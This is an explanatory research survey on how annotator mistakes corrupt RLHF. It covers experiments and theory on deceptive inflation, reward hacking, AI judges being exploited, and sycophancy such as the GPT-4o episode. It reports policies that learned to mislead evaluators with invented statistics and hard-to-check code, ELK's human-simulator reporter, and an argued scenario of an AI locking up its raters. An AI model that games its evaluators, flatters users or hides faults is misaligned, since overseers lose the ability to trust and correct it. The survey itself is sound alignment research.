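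Lang and colleagues prove that if training on believed returns produces a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look equally good to the annotator, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation or overjustification. The argument is short. By definition,

believed return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

The trained policy has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its average underestimation error must be lower.

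The model assumes that annotators weigh up every course of events that fits what they saw, which nobody does. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. An annotator who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge would avoid the problems, because the believed return would be correct on average, but would have little need to look at the logs.

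### Correcting for what the annotator believed

If developers know what the annotator thought happened, they can treat the label as a judgment of that rather than of what actually happened. In the robot hand example, they would treat the positive feedback as evidence that the evaluators like grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for being in front of the ball. Reddy and colleagues similarly estimated demonstrators' false beliefs before inferring the demonstrators' goals.

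Lang and colleagues tested this on the two software examples with a simulated annotator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four test cases, and the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the labels in that case didn't fully determine the reward.

In the fourth case, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so the labels determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success. Suppose the annotator thinks the two are equally likely. A reward model that gives 10 points to each then fits the labels as well as one that gives 0 to a success with error messages left on and 20 to a success with them switched off. The second model gives the agent the most reward if it switches them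 off every time. No number of labels of this kind would distinguish the two reward models, even though the developers know the annotator's beliefs perfectly.

Lang and Forré extend the theory to annotators who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who can read every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct. In their version, the annotator cares about certain features of an output, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The output's true return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the annotator likes or dislikes it. The annotator's feedback is the same sum, calculated from the features they believe are present.

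In one example, an evaluator judges four blocks of code, misses a vulnerability in one, and so believes that all four are free of vulnerabilities. The scores therefore contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward model that gives extra reward for them fits the feedback perfectly.

A fifth block solves the problem if it contains a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Suppose the evaluator gives 5 points to a valid block that they think is safe, and −5 to a similar block with a vulnerability they can see. The difference shows that a visible vulnerability lowers the score by 10 points. The developers can then subtract 10 points from the score of the block with the hidden vulnerability, even though the evaluator still thinks it is safe.

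Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the developers can recover the true return this way if the real features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that the annotator believed were present in the outputs they judged. This condition is also necessary if the developers know nothing else about what the annotator values. Roughly, the annotator must have recognised every feature that matters at least once, in combinations varied enough to separate each feature's effect from the others.

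The main weakness of this approach is that the developers have to know which features matter to the annotator, which of those features each output really has, and which the annotator thinks it has. To subtract 10 points for a hidden vulnerability, a person or a tool has to find it first. If the developers can find it, they could often tell the annotator about it instead.

Lang and Forré hope that a large AI model could supply this knowledge. They prove that the developers' list of features can differ from the annotator's, as long as it can express every combination of true return and feedback that the annotator's features could produce, and the feedback then leaves no ambiguity. They suggest that the internal representations of existing models might be rich enough for this. They call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical. The AI model would have to represent both the truth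 about an output and what a person would mistakenly believe about it, and the developers would have to be able to extract both.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An annotator may also see an output clearly, understand it, and still be wrong about the agent that produced it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two clips of a self-driving car, one taking a short road along a cliff edge and the other a longer road away from the cliff. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the trained car will only imitate the clip imperfectly, training it on a label that favours the short road may cause it to drive off the cliff.

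Dandekar and colleagues propose a version of the preference formula in which annotators judge an action by how well they expect the agent to do afterwards. The ideal belief for annotators to hold about the agent is then whichever one leads to the best policy that training can produce, and this is usually not the belief that the agent will be perfect.

They also prove a limit on the damage from a false belief, assuming error-free labels on single steps and an agent that follows every label. If the annotator misjudges the long-run value of an action by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100δ, so it guarantees little for long tasks.

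They then tested the idea with simulated annotators and a simulated agent on a seven-by-seven grid. Reaching the goal earned 200 points and falling off a cliff lost 200. The agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and each annotator assumed a particular share when labelling routes. When the agent never moved at random, labels from annotators who assumed this led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for annotators who assumed random moves half the time. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was the 10% level, where annotators who wrongly assumed the agent never moved at random did better.

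To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a video of a car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. All three groups then compared the same kinds of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, though always legally. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no video.

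The analysis included 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers in which they reported extremely high confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that a short video can shift labels, but weaker evidence of how much it would shift ordinary annotators' labels. The study didn't train a car on the labels, so it doesn't show which group's labels were better. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. Either would be much easier than estimating every annotator's beliefs.

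### Labels without a stable preference behind them

These corrections all assume that the annotator has a preference but applies it to a mistaken understanding of the output. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no stable preference to recover. They draw on the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without having an opinion. In other cases, people have relevant considerations in mind but form a preference only when asked, and it depends on which consideration happens to come up.

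Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and preferences constructed on the spot in PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

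PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is, gives a better idea of how often the same person rates equivalent requests differently. Ghafouri and colleagues identified pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

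This inconsistency does not average out as random inconsistency mostly would, because the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate, because there is no agreed list of harmful requests to check them against. Consistency also has a possible confound, since somebody who rated every request at 100 would be perfectly consistent and would also raise the average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model. Their data are also ratings on a scale. Choices between two outputs may be more stable, since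 Christiano and colleagues found comparisons to be much more consistent than scores.

Wu's study did use comparisons. It adapted a 2005 psychology experiment on choice blindness, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs. After half of the choices, the participant had to explain the decision on a new page that showed only the selected answer. On four of those pages, the software displayed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

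Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The software then swapped in a rival answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% failure rate shows that people often fail to notice when someone misreports their choice, not that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. The participants chose before the swap, and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded those choices correctly. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the participant's explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of their reasons. In 21% it matched the swapped answer, and in most of the rest it was too vague to match either. To find out whether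 the choices were stable, an experimenter would have to show participants the same pair again, which Wu leaves for future work.

Wu also tested 15 AI models as judges, all released in 2024 or 2025. After each model had compared two answers, the next message calmly stated that it had preferred the one it had rejected, and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Some models seemed to rely on their earlier explanations remaining in the conversation. When the models had given their choices without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every false statement. Most of the models also gave way when the experimenter openly disagreed with them, at a median rate of 91.4%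 among the 13 models with clean data. An automated labelling system normally has no reason to challenge its judge's choices, so this result matters mainly when a person or another AI can talk to the judge before it gives its verdict.

### A consistent annotator can be consistently wrong

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people agreed with themselves, and Wu checked whether people noticed a swap. Neither tested whether annotators pick the right answer to questions that have one. An unstable preference means something different for those questions. If a person's view of a role model changes from day to day, there may be no settled opinion for the AI to learn. But one of two proofs may be wrong even if a person keeps switching between them, and that person needs more information or better help.

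For questions with a correct answer, consistency can be a misleading guide to accuracy. Suppose an annotator has an independent 70% chance of picking the right answer each time they see a pair. They will contradict themselves on 42% of repeated pairs (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). An annotator who falls for the misleading citation every time will always be wrong but never contradict themselves. A filter that removes inconsistent annotators would therefore remove the more accurate of the two.

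## What happens when a model is trained on mistaken labels

Training favours the answers that the reward model scores highest, whether they are good or merely overrated. The policy can therefore learn to give an overrated answer even if the reward model scores the other 99 in 100 correctly.

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same question and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 99% of the model's answers are honest, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores them accurately. The other 1% contain an invented quotation from an expert. These answers have a true quality of 2, but the reward model gives them 12 because annotators mistook such quotations for real ones.

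| Number of answers | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

With 10 answers, there is only a 10% chance that any of them contains an invented quotation, so having more to choose from mostly helps. With 100 answers, the chance is 63%, and the chosen answer is on average slightly worse than a random one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the original model produces it and how many answers the developers draw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In this example, the developers should stop at about 10 answers, but they would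 need to know the answers' true quality to find that out.

Reinforcement learning can shift answers further from the original model's usual behaviour than best-of-n sampling can. Best-of-n only returns answers that the original model would sometimes write, whereas reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely at every training step. A high-scoring trick that starts in 1% of answers can become the policy's usual answer.

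The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used one reward model as the annotator and treated its scores as the truth. They then fitted other reward models to its labels and optimised policies against those. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that as the policy drifts from where it started, the true score first rises, roughly with the square root of the drift, and then declines. This happened with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues also tried the usual penalty on drift. For a given amount of drift, it raised the score the policy was trained on but made no measurable difference to the true score.

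Developers can also fit several reward models and combine their scores. Such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They probably help less when the annotators are wrong, because reward models fitted to the same mistaken labels tend to make the same mistakes.

### A policy that became more convincing

In the 2022 experiment, the labels were right by definition, and the errors came from fitting the reward model. People can often catch these errors because the outputs look odd. But if annotators have blind spots, the policy might learn outputs that fool both them and the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people.

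The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

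For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human labels for programming, so they imitated how annotators check programs. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

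Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run them on their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Setting | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
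|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF. This rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming.

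The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540).

Some outputs show what the policies had learned. One answer about open-access journals included made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The policy's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of them, but its code was tidy enough for people to find the mistake.

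As a control, the researchers rewarded policies for being correct. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase in false positives.

### The policy could not see most of the story

Three other researchers had planned to build on this result, but they found problems in the code that they thought could explain much of it.

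The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text. The policy received little of the story, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that they contained too little to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. Without that information, a policy can only learn to argue better for a guess. When the critics reran the original setup, each trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and that letter was A in some runs and B in others.

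They then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward to above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the hacking disappeared.

The missing story may not fully explain the reward hacking. In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still saw no reward hacking. So changing the model or the prompts had been enough to remove it, but they didn't test which. They also counted a run as hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. That definition excludes a policy that grew more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which is roughly what the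 human study had found.

The original team replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed supervision. Annotators with a few minutes can't check every argument against a long article, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. The team had never prompted the policy to deceive or given it examples of deception. They also said that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, but granted that the leading companies may have the resources to avoid it.

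This is a good defence of the reward model, because an annotator who has a source but doesn't consult it is in much the same position as one who never had it. It's a weaker defence of what happened to the policy, since developers normally want the AI to read the document it is answering questions about. The published paper also didn't mention that the code had cut most of the passage.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so they did not refute its main observation that people accepted more wrong answers from the policy after this training. For the reading task, this is good evidence that a policy can become more persuasive when it can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people when the policy could have found the right answer.

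The programming result is less in doubt. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics didn't retrain this policy, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

In the original experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model had the story, and in the repaired experiment both did. None of these runs tested a policy that had the story with a reward model that didn't, which is the case that matters most for annotators who don't know the correct behaviour.

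### Agreeing with the user

Annotators can also reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who needs correcting. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 266 misconceptions to compare replies that corrected the user with replies that agreed. The researchers made each agreeing reply as convincing as they could by picking the best of 4,096 attempts.

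The reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

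These workers couldn't always tell which of two well-written replies was true. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so replies that agreed with the misconceptions weren't flattering them.

Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning with the same reward model increased others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't have been its only cause.

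More recent evidence suggests that human labels' bias toward agreeing with the user is usually small and depends on who gives the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess 41,783 examples from three human preference datasets. It measured the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

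The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, in which case it does no harm. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, while the crowd-workers hired for HH-RLHF only imagined having written the requests. This may explain part of the gap, though the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

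### When user ratings became a reward

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

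The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

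Users rate answers about their own lives and ideas, without instructions, and may approve of an answer because it makes them feel better. Paid annotators usually have guidelines and no personal stake in the answer. The episode is strong evidence that a company can make a model more sycophantic by rewarding what people like, but because of these differences it is a poor guide to how often paid annotators make the same mistake. It also wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much each change had contributed.

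Collecting more of the same kind of feedback before release didn't reveal the problem. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the users' reactions.

### Whether a better judge slows the hacking

AI judges can also introduce sycophancy if their instructions reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges whose grading instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that downplayed those values. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers chose values likely to produce it.

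With AI judges, researchers can also repeat the training many times and see how quickly a policy learns to exploit its judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared two explanations. One is that the speed depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, so a policy should take longer to exploit a judge that is far more capable than it is. The other is that the speed depends only on the judge's ability.

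Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The experiments used 12 combinations of these policies and eight judge models, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward reflected the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

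The judges came to accept more solutions in all 11 combinations for which Wang logged acceptance rates, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The mistakes looked like ordinary solutions. For example, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

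When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The policy was thus able to improve, but training with the AI judges mostly made it more convincing. The policy and the judge both had the whole problem, so missing information can't explain this result, though it might explain the one in the reading experiment. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat.

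Wang compared how far the hacking went by dividing the rise in each judge's false-positive rate by the largest rise possible. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is 31 of a possible 84 points, or about 0.37. This share was lower for judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was weaker (−0.30), and the interval included zero.

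Wang tested whether the gap between judge and policy determines how quickly false positives rise, using pairs of judge-policy combinations chosen in advance. In one pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its 0.5-billion policy, in both relative size and measured skill, than a 7-billion judge had over its 1.5-billion policy. If the gap determined the speed, false positives should have risen no faster with the 3-billion judge. But they reached half of their possible rise in about 26 steps with that judge, compared with about 90 with the 7-billion judge. A second pair gave the same result.

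This is evidence against the gap explanation, but twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. A bigger judge also isn't necessarily safer. Three judges from different model families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy.

The study is also narrow. It used one task, tiny models by 2026 standards, and two to four runs per combination. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

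Most importantly, nearly all the judges were at least as capable as the policy. The one judge smaller than its policy could solve about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). It did no worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but that judge accepted almost every wrong solution by the end, which left little room to do worse. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who know less than the policy. Earlier work on using debate to limit reward hacking found that the problem gets worse with such judges.

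## Whether human judgements carry over to domains no annotator understands

A mathematician can judge a one-page proof in an afternoon, but not a 1,147-page one. Developers who want a reward model for long proofs therefore have to train it on labels for short ones and hope that it applies the same standard. But the model might learn to approve valid proofs, or it might learn to approve proofs in which a careful reader would find no mistake. Both rules fit the labels, because careful readers find the mistakes in one-page proofs. The rules lead to different verdicts on a long proof when its only mistakes are too subtle for the reader to find.

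Training can only compare a model's answers with the labels, and people can only supply reliable labels where they can judge. Two rules that agree wherever people can judge fit the data equally well, even if they differ elsewhere. With just 20 yes-or-no questions that nobody can judge, over a million rules (2 to the power of 20) fit every label and differ only on those questions. More labels of the same kind won't rule out any of them. How the model answers those questions depends on which rule training tends to find, and developers have little direct control over that.

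Most of these rules, such as judging short proofs by their logic and long ones by their commas, are too odd for a model to learn. But a model could plausibly learn either "valid" or "a careful reader would find no mistake", since both are fairly natural rules.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary case of this. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the results. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

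Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would rate the resulting video highly because it would look perfect. But the predictor can predict that video correctly only if its internal calculations represent the fact that the camera would stop showing the real room. To extract this information, the researchers add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious and people are sure of the answer.

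Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Still there | Still there | Still there |
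| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The AI clumsily covers the camera and a thief takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The AI swaps it for a perfect fake | Gone | Still there | Still there |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. If the developers leave such cases out of the training data, both reporters score equally well. If they include them, the person's label is wrong and matches the human simulator's answer, so training favours the human simulator. An AI judged by a human simulator can then succeed by fooling people, as it could before anyone added the reporter.

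Christiano, Cotra and Xu find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer and translating may be the most natural way to do the rest. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any strategy once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They therefore show that such labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't estimate how often training would fail to produce one.

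### Labels from better-informed people

One remedy is to find labels that the human simulator would get wrong. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, but the operator and the observer each consider only a few. The operator exploits a flaw that the observer does not check, so the observer concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, it will be correct, and a reporter that simulates the observer will be wrong.

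However, a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still fail when a stronger AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Developers could also use AI assistants to teach people more before they label anything. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable and that the teaching works as well as possible. They still find a gap, because explaining some knowledge to people may take far more resources than training a model to acquire it. In their example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If developers don't have the resources to explain everything the predictor has learned, the reporter can simulate the best-informed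 person they could produce with the resources they have.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But that model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict what the camera shows and still be unable to say where the diamond is.

They conclude that better data isn't enough in the worst case, and that developers also need a way to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one candidate, which is to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A direct translator's answer depends on what happened, while a human simulator that sees a convincing video will presumably keep answering "still there". But the human simulator can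 get round this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would see a 1% chance of theft, it can answer "gone" 1% of the time, so its answers vary but don't depend on whether the diamond is still there.

### Predicting the raters' mistakes

If people label only what they understand and never make a mistake, the two reporters do equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that real labels favour the wrong one. In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a list of reasons to expect disaster from powerful AI, he points out that raters make systematic errors, which a learner can describe compactly and predict. The best explanation of their ratings is therefore a psychological theory of the raters that includes their mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that learned this theory perfectly and maximised its ratings would seek out situations in which the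 raters are wrong, and that this would kill the raters.

When errors are rare, how much this matters depends on the number of labels. If a model learns from 10,000 yes-or-no labels and 1% are wrong, a model that tracks the truth has to treat those 100 labels as noise. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, its total loss is 808 bits higher than that of a model that predicts every label, mistakes included. That is about the space needed to store 100 typed characters. A learner looking for the shortest overall description of the labels will include a rule for when raters go wrong if the rule fits into less space than that, as "Raters believe a claim if it cites a real paper" does at 47 characters.

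If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the difference shrinks to 114 bits, or about 14 characters. With a million labels, it rises back to about 11,400 bits. Neural networks don't literally search for the shortest description, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Yudkowsky's argument still holds at low error rates if the errors are regular and there are enough labels. Rare errors can also become common once a policy starts exploiting them, as happened with the invented quotations that started in 1% of answers.

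The argument is weaker when raters make different mistakes. Those mistakes behave like random error, so the right answer still scores higher as long as most raters pick it. A model could learn the individual mistakes only if it could identify the rater, which may sometimes be possible when chatbot users rate answers in their own conversations. The errors that most raters share remain, and in a domain nobody understands they are probably a large part of the total, because all the raters lack the same knowledge.

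Predicting ratings is also different from pursuing them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's argument, Eli Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model would be fatal rather than only losing some value. The other participant replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. An AI may also understand what makes people happy without aiming at it, because aiming at high ratings earns more reward whenever the two differ in training.

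Tyre objects that trainers would punish crude ways of getting high ratings, such as locking raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button. The reply is that an AI that understood its training would behave well in a simulated test, because the real raters would mark it down for misbehaving. Outside the simulation, it could get excellent ratings by locking up the real raters.

Tyre still thinks that simple lessons from early training, such as not hurting people, might survive because the AI learned them before it understood where its ratings came from. He notices that the AI would have to generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to "don't harm people", but not as far as "do whatever the rating process rewards". Whether an AI would generalise only that far seems to be the central question, and the dialogue's only evidence on it comes from imagined systems.

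One commenter raises a mathematical objection. Suppose a rating is the true value of an outcome plus an independent error. If extreme true values are easier to reach than extreme errors, selecting very strongly for high ratings also produces very high true value. Another commenter replies that ratings far from the training data may be only weakly related to true value, so treating them as true value plus a well-behaved error assumes too much.

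### Weak labels for a strong student

One reason for hope is that a strong model may already have the right concept. A model that can write complicated programs probably represents whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's concepts the developers want, and flawed labels might manage that, just as a misspelled name can still identify a person.

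Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a weak AI model in the human's place. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

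PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 50%. It is 0% if the student does no better than its supervisor and 100% if training on the supervisor's weak labels works as well as training on correct ones. This is the same calculation as in sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-experts.

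The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They had to answer 22 sets of language questions, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

| Task | PGR from ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
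| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Predicting preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because the training only rewarded them for matching the supervisors' labels. But the results were worst for predicting preferences, the task most relevant to this report. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models well beyond human ability.

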